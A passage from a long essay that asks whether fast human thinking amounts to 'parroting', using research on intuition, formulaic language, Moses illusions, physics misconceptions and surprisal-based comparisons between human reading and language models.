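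The paper appeared together with 34 commentaries. Aliya Dewey objected that De Neys had argued against too strong a claim. Few people need to believe that certain answers can *only* come from deliberation, and the weaker claim that deliberation makes certain answers more likely might well survive. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, raised a more fundamental objection. Nearly all this research uses problems that set two answers against each other, and showing that one process interferes with another reveals little about what the losing process can do on its own. If Feiman is right, decades of this research have taught psychologists more about how fast thinking handles conflicting answers than about what it can do in general.

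De Neys proposes that most intuitions start as slow thinking and become automatic through practice. Adults worked with fractions for years at school, so ratios can influence their judgments without any effort. Training studies support him. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) gave people a short explanation of the logic behind problems like the one about the boxers. Afterwards, most people solved new ones correctly on their first, hurried attempt. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) had participants work through 50 bat-and-ball problems and control versions with no such help. Most kept making the same mistake, but the few who caught on tended to get the next problems right on their first hunch.

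### "Paris", "10 cents" and "Get out"

Someone asked for the capital of France will say "Paris", someone given the bat-and-ball problem will probably say "10 cents", and a fire officer who dislikes the feel of a burning room says "Get out". All three answers can come within a second or two and without noticeable effort, but they have very little else in common.

When someone names Paris as the capital of France, they are producing a retrieved statement, one they learned earlier and now repeat whole. If fast thinking includes parroting in the ability sense, retrieved statements are the place to look for it. But most people who answer "Paris" also know that a train there from London leaves the country, and they would question a map that put the city on the Mediterranean. A quiz contestant who has memorised "Burkina Faso, Ouagadougou" may well answer faster, but can do much less with the answer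 if they don't know which continent either is on.

"10 cents" is a heuristic guess, the result of a shortcut that often works. People get it by subtraction, not by recalling an answer they learned at school, and the same subtraction gives them 90 cents for the banana. They are applying a method to a new case, but it's the wrong method. Like the parroting speaker, the "hopeless" participants can't correct their answer when shown that its consequences are wrong. But they worked that answer out themselves, so "stubborn" or "confused" seems a better description of them than "parroting".

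Some fast answers are harder to classify as habit or skill. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", although it was Noah who had the Ark. The question is similar enough to the familiar story to prompt the familiar answer. Beucler (2025), in *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow*, used such questions in a two-response experiment and found that people don't necessarily need to deliberate to avoid the error. Their accuracy on the first attempt tended to depend on how closely the wrong word was related in meaning to the right one. Those who made the error were less confident even when hurried, so people can give an answer that looks like pure recitation and still have a faint sense that something is wrong.

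A fast judgment can be a trained skill. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied decisions under pressure, tells of a fire lieutenant whose crew was hosing what seemed an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond to the water as expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on fell in. The seat of the fire was in the basement. The lieutenant had never learned a sentence such as "leave a kitchen that is hot and quiet." Drawing on Klein's work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites experienced chess players and nurses who care for newborns as people who decide well without consciously weighing options.

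A sceptic could say that expertise is just a very large store of memories, but an expert can recognise familiar parts and still judge a new whole. Chess seems to show how much memory matters. In a classic experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, published in 1973, a master who looked at a real position for a few seconds could put back far more of the pieces than a beginner could, but had almost no advantage when the pieces stood at random. The master evidently recognises familiar groupings. Most middlegame positions are still new as wholes, just as a sentence can be new to a fluent reader who has seen every word in it before.

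Experts can't tell from their confidence whether a hunch comes from skill, and neither can anyone else. In 2009 Klein, who had spent his career admiring expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his exposing its mistakes, published a joint paper on when to trust it. They settled on two conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback good enough to learn them. Firefighters and chess players meet both, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead mostly do not, however long they have been at it. A pundit may therefore feel as sure as the fire lieutenant did without having the skill to justify it.

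Fast answers can reflect skill even on the short test that includes the bat and ball problem. Another question on the test describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days, and asks when it covered half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the right one is 47. In *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a blogger claims to hate effortful thought but finds 24 completely unappealing, having long ago got used to exponential growth. The same person has to stare at the bat and ball problem for a minute and can't shake the obvious wrong answer. The blogger says their score ought to be zero if the test measured a general taste for reflection, as people often assume it does.

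### Ryle on habit

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), written before anyone spoke of two systems, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished habits from intelligent capacities. Each performance of a pure habit copies the ones before it, whereas in an intelligent capacity earlier performances modify later ones, and the person is still learning. Soldiers acquire their drill movements as habits, and Ryle thought children acquire the multiplication tables in the same way. His example of an intelligent capacity is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. The mountaineer doesn't recite rules about ice, but each step takes account of the last one and of what might go wrong with the next.

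Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering the right rule and then following it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well required considering another rule first, nobody could ever begin. De Neys's objection to the idea that slow thinking has to switch itself on has much the same structure. If Ryle is right, the mountaineer's intelligence is in how he adjusts his steps, and we needn't look for a hidden, speeded-up piece of slow thinking inside every good fast answer.

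A habit and a skill can look identical until the situation changes, so changing the situation is a practical way to tell them apart. "Fine, thanks" is a good reply in a corridor, but a patient who says it to the doctor just before describing the pain that prompted the visit has produced a replica of earlier replies. The answer "5 cents" can be tested in the same way. If the total becomes $2.30 and the difference $2.00, someone with the skill will say 15 cents about as easily as before, while someone who only remembers the earlier answer will not. The few participants who caught on in Raoelison and De Neys's experiment passed a test of this kind, and the workers who priced the wrong object failed one.

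Most people mix habit and skill more than Ryle's distinction between them suggests. The chess master's judgment depends on groupings of pieces learned through years of repetition, and Ryle himself acknowledged that training involves a good deal of drill. A child may recite the seven times table by habit and an hour later use it intelligently to share out sweets. So a statement made by habit may be parroting, but the habit alone doesn't prove that it is.

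### Is the division in two a myth?

Some psychologists think the two types of thinking described so far don't exist. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that dual-process theories group together properties that don't belong together. A process can be unintentional without being unconscious, or effortless and yet under control. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose without paying attention to it, so driving doesn't fit a theory in which intentional processes are always effortful. Melnikoff and Bargh said that nobody had shown that the properties occur together, and that there was good evidence they often don't.

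A group that included De Neys, Evans and Stanovich replied in the same year that current theories don't make this claim. Evans and Stanovich had already answered a similar charge in 2013. Two earlier critics had taken six pairs of opposites, which can combine in $2^6 = 64$ ways, and complained that a dual-process theory would allow only two of those combinations. Evans and Stanovich doubted that any theory in psychology could meet this standard and said that theirs didn't need to, because one property that reliably separates the two types is enough.

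The reply works, but if autonomy and low demand on working memory are all that define fast thinking, we can no longer infer that a "System 1" answer was unconscious, biased or even quick. Those inferences made the idea popular. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, went further and argued that their final model looks much like the single-process theory they were opposing. De Neys treats the question of one process or two as separate from his own argument, which requires only that intuition and deliberation differ in some way, whether in kind or in degree.

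Economists have gone on using the division because it makes for tractable models, and one of these can look like support for the parrot comparison. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) give the probability that a person picks option $x$ from a set $S$ as

$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}(x \text{ is best in } S)$$

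With probability $\alpha$, the slow system takes over and picks the best option. Otherwise the fast system chooses an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight $w$, which is also how a program samples a token from a language model's probabilities. The similarity is real but shows very little, because the formula would be the same whether the weights reflected familiarity, the order of items in a list or twenty years of fighting fires. Like the term "next-token predictor", the formula describes how an answer is picked without specifying what went into the weights.

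If Melnikoff and Bargh are right and psychology eventually drops the two types, "Paris" would still come from memory, "10 cents" from a bad subtraction and "Get out" from long practice. But the claim that people parrot when they think fast would fail, because "thinking fast" would no longer name a single thing people do.

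## What people repeat but cannot use

Fast thinking may be too varied to count as parroting, but people do repeat things they can't use, and some writers think they do so most of the time. Robin Hanson, who had been a professor for eighteen years when he wrote *Better Babblers*, says the median student leaves a course knowing which words to use, which ones go together and which combinations sound approving. He says that when an exam question has a right answer that differs from the one these associations suggest, most students usually get it wrong.

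Students of economics, Hanson's own subject, often hear that rent control causes shortages. Suppose apartments in a town rent for $1,000 a month, the council forbids rents above $1,500, and an exam asks what will happen to the supply. A student who has learned only that "rent control" goes with "shortage" will predict a shortage. A student who knows why a ceiling causes shortages will see that this one changes nothing, because nobody was charging that much.

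Hanson calls the weaker student's knowledge "low order correlations". The lowest orders cover which words are common and which words tend to follow others, and higher orders take account of more of the preceding words. He calls talk that relies mostly on the low orders "babbling", and hears it in chat about the weather, in TED talks and in public intellectuals talking about quantum mechanics. He treats prediction and understanding as compatible, since an expert's knowledge also shows up as correlations, but ones of a very high order that a deep structure of concepts produces.

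His evidence comes from one professor's marking and includes no counts. The examples from polite conversation are weaker than the one from the exam. Someone who asks "How is your mother?" may be following a script, but they know what a mother is and will drop the script on hearing that she has died.

### Passwords and cached thoughts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, made a similar complaint about schools in 2007. *Guessing the Teacher's Password* describes a teacher who asks a class why a metal plate beside a radiator is warmer on the side facing away from the heat. A student who has heard the teacher say "heat conduction" all term gives that answer. But conduction would make the near side warmer, so the phrase can't explain what the student is feeling. In an earlier telling of the story, the teacher had turned the plate around just before class. Yudkowsky calls the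 phrase a password because the student can use it to please the teacher but not to predict what a thermometer would show. At nine, Yudkowsky was proud of knowing that light is made of waves, but learned what a physicist means by "wave" only years later, after working on the wave equation on and off for three days.

Yudkowsky goes much further in *Cached Thoughts*, from the same year, calling it "a good guess" that most human cognition consists of looking up stored results. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain that has to respond quickly can't take many steps one after another. A programmer working with such slow parts would store results and look them up later, which is called caching.

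That may well be right, but it leaves open what the brain stores. A chess master's familiar groupings of pieces would be cached, and so would "Death gives meaning to life", a line Yudkowsky thinks people complete automatically. But the groupings help the master judge positions nobody has seen before, so only the line about death is a candidate for parroting. We can't use a guess about how often the brain looks things up to estimate how often it retrieves a sentence like that one.

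### Counting ready-made phrases

Linguists have counted how much of language is formulaic, meaning that it consists of phrases speakers seem to use ready-made. *Formulaic language is not all the same* (Vilkaitė, 2016) describes one of the most cited counts, which Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren published in 2000. They went through 19 extracts of 100 to 800 words by hand and judged that ready-made phrases made up 58.6% of the spoken text and 52.3% of the written. These figures alone do not show that people are parroting more than half the time.

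Vilkaitė searched four million words of British conversation, fiction, newspapers and academic prose for four kinds of phrase: idioms ("spill the beans"), phrasal verbs ("give up"), collocations ("last night") and lexical bundles, which are strings of three or more words that recur often ("in terms of"). Together they made up about 41% of the text, and lexical bundles were by far the most common.

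A pair of words qualified as a collocation if it occurred at least five times and had a mutual information score of at least 3. This score compares how often the words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{MI} = \log_2 \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}}$$

Since $2^3 = 8$, the pair has to appear at least eight times as often as it would by chance. If "hard" occurred 4,000 times in the four million words and "work" 2,000 times, they would appear side by side about twice by chance, so they would need to appear together at least 16 times.

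Counting ready-made phrases doesn't show whether speakers understood what they were saying. A woman who tells a friend "I saw him last night" has used a collocation, but she can also say who he was, where they met and why she left early. Ready-made phrases are also faster to say and understand, which presumably leaves both speaker and listener more attention for the content. The total also depends heavily on the definition, and including frequent strings such as "I think I would" can make almost anyone's speech look formulaic.

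### The unicorn with four horns

Sarah Constantin's 2019 essay on the blog Otium is mostly about how people read. One of the GPT-2 samples it discusses is about the discovery of a herd of unicorns. In it, a scientist names them "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, but in the next sentence they have four horns.

Either sentence would be plausible by itself in a press release about unicorns. To catch the mistake, a reader has to remember the single horn when the next sentence mentions four. An attentive reader may also wonder what a Roman poet has to do with horns. Constantin noticed none of this when skimming, and a few acquaintances found nothing wrong in the samples even when asked to look for flaws. Interest in the subject also mattered. GPT-2's text about Spanish history struck Constantin as obviously absurd, but its text about video games, which Constantin doesn't care about,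 looked fine.

A reader who misses a change in the number of a unicorn's horns has failed to check somebody else's words, which is a different failing from being unable to write sensible ones. A reply under the essay claims that unfocused people are "probably doing something very similar to a bot" when they write, and compares GPT-2 to the average post on Medium, a blogging site. Another commenter asked for examples and objected that GPT-2 contradicted itself in a way people rarely do, even online. The objection seems right, because a bored person writing about a unicorn may well be dull but will hardly ever change the number of its horns from one sentence to the next.

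Constantin also reports interviewing job applicants who all seemed bright, though the vast majority couldn't solve a simple math problem. Two commenters replied that they could easily tell who was clever from casual conversation, and Constantin conceded that it might have been a mistake to assume everyone shared this experience. At most, the interviews show that fluent talk is poor evidence of mathematical ability.

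### Two of every kind

Long before GPT-2, psychologists studied careless reading by asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. In the original 1981 experiments, people knew that some questions might be unanswerable, but 52.3% of the time they still gave the answer that would fit the undistorted question, such as "two" for the question about Noah. The illusion disappeared when the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon.

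*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) tested whether people notice the error in a trick question and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. In four experiments, 914 participants chose from a list of answers that always included an option for questions with no answer. One trick question asked which instrument made Lance Armstrong famous. In the first experiment, participants still fell for an average of 9.74 out of 20 trick questions.

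People who make this mistake usually know the relevant fact. In another experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach asked participants afterwards for the missing fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. Excluding every question on which someone lacked the fact lowered the error rate only from 54% to 52%. These people had the knowledge and failed to use it, like Leibniz's drunkard, so they weren't parroting in the ability sense. The most likely explanation is that people match a question only roughly against what they remember, so a man from the Bible, an ark and some animals are close enough to the story they know.

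Extra time helped participants in one of Beucler's experiments, but they still got nearly two-thirds of the trick questions wrong. They got 20.4% right when they had to answer quickly while remembering a pattern, and 35.9% when they then saw the questions again with no time limit.

### Giving way at the photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, looked for inattention in ordinary life. In their best-known experiment, a researcher approached people at a photocopier in the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one (the researcher was in a rush) and some with an empty one, "because I have to make copies". A request counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the researcher had more. Silicon Canals gives these rates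 of agreement for the 120 adults who took part:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large request | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, as if people had heard a request and a "because" and hadn't listened to the rest, but it made no difference when the favour was large. Popular retellings often leave out the large request and suggest that the word "because" is enough to get people to agree.

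The result is also less certain than its fame suggests. In the small-request condition, 60% was 9 people out of 15 and 93% was 14 out of 15, a difference of five people. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports 1,514 citations of the paper, many by researchers who expressed no doubts about it. The blogger searched for replications and found *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), which compared new requests with the original ones in studies of 42 and 96 people. Neither study replicated the original result. Folkes also found that people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they had evidently listened to the reason.

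*Individual differences in susceptibility to mindlessness*, a 2009 follow-up described that year in *Would you give way at the photocopier?*, found that students who closely monitor the impression they make gave way less often than others, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

Even if the original effect is real, it concerns people hearing a request, not people repeating something they can't explain. Letting a stranger copy five pages takes little time or effort, and most of us wouldn't examine the stranger's reasons closely. Asking people afterwards why they agreed wouldn't tell us much either, since people often misreport their reasons.

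The large request suggests that people pay more attention when more is at stake. Experiments with money give less support to the idea that they also do better. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered some participants 30 cents for each right answer and took away 30 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score would earn €12. Across two experiments, participants with this incentive fell for an average of 7.78 of the 20 trick questions, compared with 8.92 for those without the incentive. But they didn't reliably give more right answers. Mostly they protected their winnings by choosing "don't know". In Nairobi, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students about a month's income for solving reasoning problems, including some like the bat-and-ball problem. The students took about 40% longer and did slightly better or no better. People can try harder when the stakes are high and still not know how to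 solve the problem.

### A thousand physics problems

The best evidence that people parrot in the ability sense comes from physics teaching. In 1992 David Hestenes and two colleagues published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of about 30 questions on motion and force that requires no calculation. The wrong options come from beliefs students commonly hold. In one question, a heavy truck hits a small car, and students must compare the forces the two exert on each other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, and the car suffers more damage because the same force accelerates a lighter object more. Many students who can recite "for every action there is an equal and opposite reaction" answer that the truck exerts the greater force.

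Richard Hake compiled results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students in 1998, mostly using this test or its predecessor. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

$$g = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}}$$

Traditional lecture courses averaged a gain of 0.23, so a class that started at 40% would finish at about 54%. In courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback, the average was 0.48, which would take the same class to about 69%. Hake relied on teachers to send in their results, and those whose new methods had failed may not have done so. Still, the lecture results show that a term of physics can do little to change what students believe about a collision.

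More practice doesn't necessarily improve understanding. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak (2002) studied 27 Korean university students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the usual misconceptions about basic mechanics. Those who had solved more problems understood hardly any better than those who had solved fewer. The sample was small, and nobody had solved fewer than 300 problems, so the study doesn't show whether the first few hundred helped.

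These students were doing more than parroting. They could apply their formulas to new numbers, which someone who had only memorised the answers couldn't do. They also reached their wrong answers by reasoning. Nobody teaches students that the truck pushes harder; they infer it from experience, in which big things tend to damage small ones. When Eric Mazur gave a test of this kind at Harvard, a student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or how the student actually thought about these things. The student had kept Newton's laws for exams and a homemade physics for everything else, so if the student was parroting either, it was Newton's laws, even though they were correct.

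### How does a zip work?

People often don't realize when they know only the words. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of some of these devices and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and rated themselves a third time.

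People's ratings fell once they had tried to explain, and tended to fall further after the question. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their first participants were only 16 graduate students at Yale, but they found the same pattern in later groups. The drop was smaller for facts such as capital cities, and small or absent for procedures such as baking cookies and for the plots of films, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. People can check whether they know a capital by trying to name it, but they have often watched a zip's slider close the teeth and may easily mistake that for knowing why the teeth stay closed.

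A political version of the experiment has replicated only in part. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that after people tried to explain how policies would work, they rated their understanding of the policies lower and became more moderate in their views. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work in 2021, with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people, participants again lowered their ratings of understanding, but their views didn't become more moderate.

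This illusion concerns people's estimates of what they know. It doesn't by itself show that they recite theories of how zips work, but it helps explain why recitation persists. Someone who can say "the slider pulls the teeth together" has no reason to look further until somebody asks how. The participants did lower their ratings of their own knowledge when they tried to answer, and researchers have since given language models a matching test.

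### Beliefs on trust

It can be sensible to repeat something one only half understands. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997), imagines a girl called Lisa whose teacher tells her that there are male and female plants. Lisa knows what "male" and "female" mean for people and animals, but she sees no such difference in plants. She can guess that the difference has something to do with reproduction. She accepts the statement because she trusts her teacher, although she couldn't say exactly what it means.

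On Sperber's account, Lisa keeps the half-understood idea inside two beliefs she understands well, that her teacher said it and that what her teacher says is true. If she has good reason to trust the teacher, she has good reason to believe the sentence. She would fail most of Hills's test today, but having the sentence lets her recognise an explanation when she gets one. A commenter on *Guessing the Teacher’s Password* made a similar point about language in general, arguing that children copy words before they understand them and that a teacher who says something baffling may not have finished explaining it.

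Adults, too, depend on beliefs they can't explain. A patient who knows nothing about cell walls may still know that antibiotics don't work on viruses, and use that belief to avoid demanding them for a cold. A commenter on *Cached Thoughts* pointed out that nobody has time to rethink everything they have heard. People can share the work, though. If 100 people each reconsider ten different beliefs, and one belief in a hundred is wrong, together they check a thousand beliefs and have only ten corrections to share.

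The arrangement fails when people trust the wrong source or forget who the source was. *Cached Thoughts* retells the story of a man who wanted to remove his chimney. Years earlier, a know-it-all neighbour had told him to knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop down a level, knock those out, and repeat until the chimney was gone. It went badly, because the neighbour knew little about chimneys. Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have looked harder at the idea if it had been his own. Unlike Lisa, he had no good reason to trust the person he was repeating. Sperber has described a subtler failure, in which readers who admire a thinker take an obscure sentence to be profound because they assume that someone so clever must have meant something by it.

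### A count nobody has made

Nobody knows what share of everyday talk people couldn't explain or apply. To find out, a researcher could record someone for a day, pick fifty of their statements at random, and ask follow-up questions about each one. In the experiments on Moses, mechanics and zips, psychologists chose questions that catch people out. Those questions can reveal recitation in a subject like physics, or careless reading, but not how common either is. Corpus linguists sample ordinary speech, but they don't go back and question the speakers.

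Whether people can use what they say probably depends on the topic. Someone who says that the bus is late can usually explain how they know, work out what follows, and change their mind if the bus arrives. They might do much worse with what they say about inflation.

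## Whether brains and language models both work by prediction

Some defenders of language models argue that people often recite, and also that the brain works by prediction. They conclude that "it just predicts the next word" is no more damning a criticism of a chatbot than it would be of a person.

That phrase combines three claims: what developers trained a system to do, what it outputs, and how it produces that output. For a chatbot, the first two are roughly true. But critics who call the model a parrot rely on the third, that it works by joining words that usually appear together. Facts about its training and output don't establish this, because they would be the same whether the model had memorised the answer to 38 × 7 or worked it out.

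### Alexander's analogy with evolution

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the critics confuse these levels. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem is thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about sex or how the right answer will lead to a good grade, a good job and eventually children. A monk can even use such a brain to choose celibacy.

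Alexander then adds a level between evolution and the individual thought. The genome is too small to hold a person's native language or their mother's face, so evolution equipped people to learn. He says their most powerful learning method is predictive coding, in which the brain keeps guessing what it will sense next and adjusts itself when it guesses wrong. In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. Children learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though Alexander admits that this oversimplifies. He concludes that people are predictors on every level where language models are.

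The evolutionary half of the argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. A system's training goal doesn't have to appear anywhere in its workings. But for the same reason, Alexander can't conclude from this argument that a model reasons. Evolution produced the knee-jerk reflex as well as the ability to do arithmetic, and training on prediction can likewise produce memorized phrases as well as methods for working out an answer. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which it is using, and Alexander cites one study that does this for how Claude places line breaks.

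The outputs don't match well either. A language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, while a person says one thing or responds without words, such as by pointing or leaving the room. People may compute something like the model's list of probabilities before they speak, but their speech doesn't show it.

The other half of the argument, that people are predictors too, depends on how brains learn.

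### Does the brain learn by predicting its senses?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to correct itself. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's well-known 1999 model of vision shows how this could work. Each level of the visual system sends a prediction to the level below, which sends back only the difference between the prediction and what it registered. Some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the small area they monitor. The model reproduced this behaviour because a long line is easy to predict from its surroundings, so it leaves little error to send up.

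In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) describes how the brain learns as perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience, and predictive coding as one of the most prominent theories about it. Alexander makes a stronger claim, that neuroscience increasingly treats predictive coding as a key organising principle of the brain.

Brains almost certainly make some predictions. Anyone who has lifted an empty milk carton they thought was full has felt one fail. The claim that people learn mainly by reducing errors in predicting what they will sense is much bolder, because they also seem to learn from rewards, instructions and imitation. Defenders can redescribe all of these as prediction, but critics see that flexibility as the theory's main weakness. They ask why, if brains try to avoid surprise, people don't shut themselves in a dark, silent room. Defenders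 usually reply that evolution has built people to expect food, warmth and company, so they would soon find the room very surprising. This answers the objection, but if theorists can choose the built-in expectations after seeing the behaviour, they can explain any behaviour.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared networks trained to predict the next token with networks trained on correct answers or by trial and error. The predicting networks matched more of the brain activity that researchers recorded while people were in the early stages of learning a language. The paper notes that this doesn't establish that prediction is necessary or sufficient for human learning. Alexander's premise is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about part of how people learn, but he uses it as if it covered nearly all of their learning.

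### Counting surprise in bits

Psychologists have better evidence about a narrower question, which is whether people find predictable words easier to read. They measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the same quantity that serves as the penalty in a language model's training:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. If a model gives "door" a probability of 0.5 after "The children ran to the", the word has a surprisal of 1 bit. "Beach", at 0.2, has about 2.3 bits, and "parliament", at perhaps 0.001, has about 10.

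John Hale proposed in 2001 that less probable words take longer to read, and Roger Levy developed the idea in 2008. In the theory's usual form, a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal, so "parliament" should take about ten times as much extra effort to read as "door".

Surprisal helps predict reading times. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, divided the words of some English stories into thirds by surprisal. Among words that scored low on the study's other measure, those in the most surprising third took about 4% longer to read than those in the least surprising third, or about 12 milliseconds more on a word that would otherwise take 300. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that surprisal also improved predictions of Chinese reading times beyond what word length and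 frequency could do, at every model size and all 40 stages of training tested.

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a related effect called the N400, a negative swing in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit. The classic example is "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks." According to *Linguistics and human brain*, a review of the field, surprisal reliably predicts this response too.

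None of this shows that readers guess the next word before they reach it. "Parliament" might slow a reader down because they expected "door", or because it is hard to work out why children would be running to a parliament. Researchers also disagree about how reading time changes with probability. If it follows surprisal, a drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.25 should slow a reader as much as a drop from 0.02 to 0.01, because both halve the probability. If it follows raw probability, as Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg argued in 2021, the first drop should slow a reader 25 times as much as the second.

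### Models that guess too well

For years, the language models that predicted text best also predicted reading times best. From about 2022, this relationship reversed. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) explains that newer models predict the next word so much better than people do that they assign high probability to words that slow human readers down.

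Oh and Linzen blame the models' memory, both of their training data and of the text they are processing. Many readers of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" can't predict the next word, "Tupelo", but a large model can. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also retain far more of the current text than people do. When a passage repeats, a model can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people guess them less accurately, and speed up their reading less, than they would if they remembered every word.

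A good memory may also be why models handle sentences like "The old man the boat" so well. Most readers take "man" as a noun, get stuck at the second "the", and have to reread "man" as a verb meaning "to crew". Models show only mild surprise, quite possibly because they can keep both readings open at once.

Researchers can make a model behave more like a person here, but it may then become worse at prediction. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) trained GPT-2 further on misleading sentences of this kind. The smallest version then accounted for between 73% and 83% of the human slowdown on new examples, depending on the type of sentence. It also fitted human reading times on ordinary text better than before, even though it predicted that text less well. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is effectively choosing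 among, rose from 53 to 80 on one set of stories.

The models also differ from people when both have to guess the next word. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed with a word by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answer was "hive", followed by "swarm". The best-matching model in the study put "swarm" first and "bee" second. Across all the sentences, the correlation between its probabilities and the proportions of people giving each word was 0.49. The model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three-quarters of people chose.

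Some of that gap may come from the task. Suppose every participant privately gave "hive" a 40% chance and "swarm" 30%, and everyone typed the word they thought more likely. "Hive" would then get 100% of the answers, even though nobody was more than 40% sure of it. Jacobs and Grobol allow for this kind of effect, suggesting that people may not choose words in proportion to how strongly the words come to mind. They also found that larger models matched people's guesses better, even though larger models fit reading times worse. So finishing a sentence and reading one probably draw on different abilities.

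### The same number from different machinery

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, think the field has stopped asking how readers do any of this. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces the probabilities. They compared three small models by reading off what each layer would predict if it were the last. For one sentence about Easter Island, the first layer of GPT-2 already predicted common words such as "the" and "a", while an early layer of Pythia predicted strings of brackets. Yet the two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92.

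If a measure is nearly the same for such different mechanisms, it can't show which one a human reader uses. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues therefore object to Oh and Linzen's plan to give models worse memories until they fit human data. They think such a model would describe the data without explaining it.

They also point to an error in the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of reading times that over 120 papers have cited and that Barenholtz used. In May 2025 its maintainers announced that the original release had paired the reading times with the wrong words, off by one position. Surprisal had still fitted these data well. The error may be less damaging than it sounds, because a hard word often slows reading of the next word too, and researchers commonly include neighbouring words in their calculations for that reason. Still, a theory about how hard a particular word is should have fitted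 reading times for the word beside it less well.

### Brain recordings

The strongest claims that brains and language models work alike came from recordings of brain activity. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) gave 43 language models the same sentences and stories that people had read or heard during recordings. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from the model's internal activity, then tested the formula on sentences they had held back.

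The best model, a large version of GPT-2, predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in two of the three sets of recordings, and 32% in the other. The scores count only explainable variation because brain recordings are very noisy. Even on the most reliable of the three sets, a perfect score meant a correlation of only 0.32 with the recorded activity. Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at next-word prediction matched the brain better (a correlation of 0.44), while skill at other language tasks made no such difference. They took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

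Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for predictions in the brain before each word arrived. They first asked 50 people to guess each next word in the transcript of a half-hour podcast. On average, people guessed right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". Words that were more predictable for people also tended to be more predictable for GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.79. GPT-2 was about as accurate as the group, with its top guess right for about 36% of the words and the group's most popular guess right for about 37%.

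Goldstein and colleagues had nine epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains listen to the same podcast. The researchers could use a word to predict a patient's brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the patient heard that word. They concluded that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word.

#### German translation and the sound of speech

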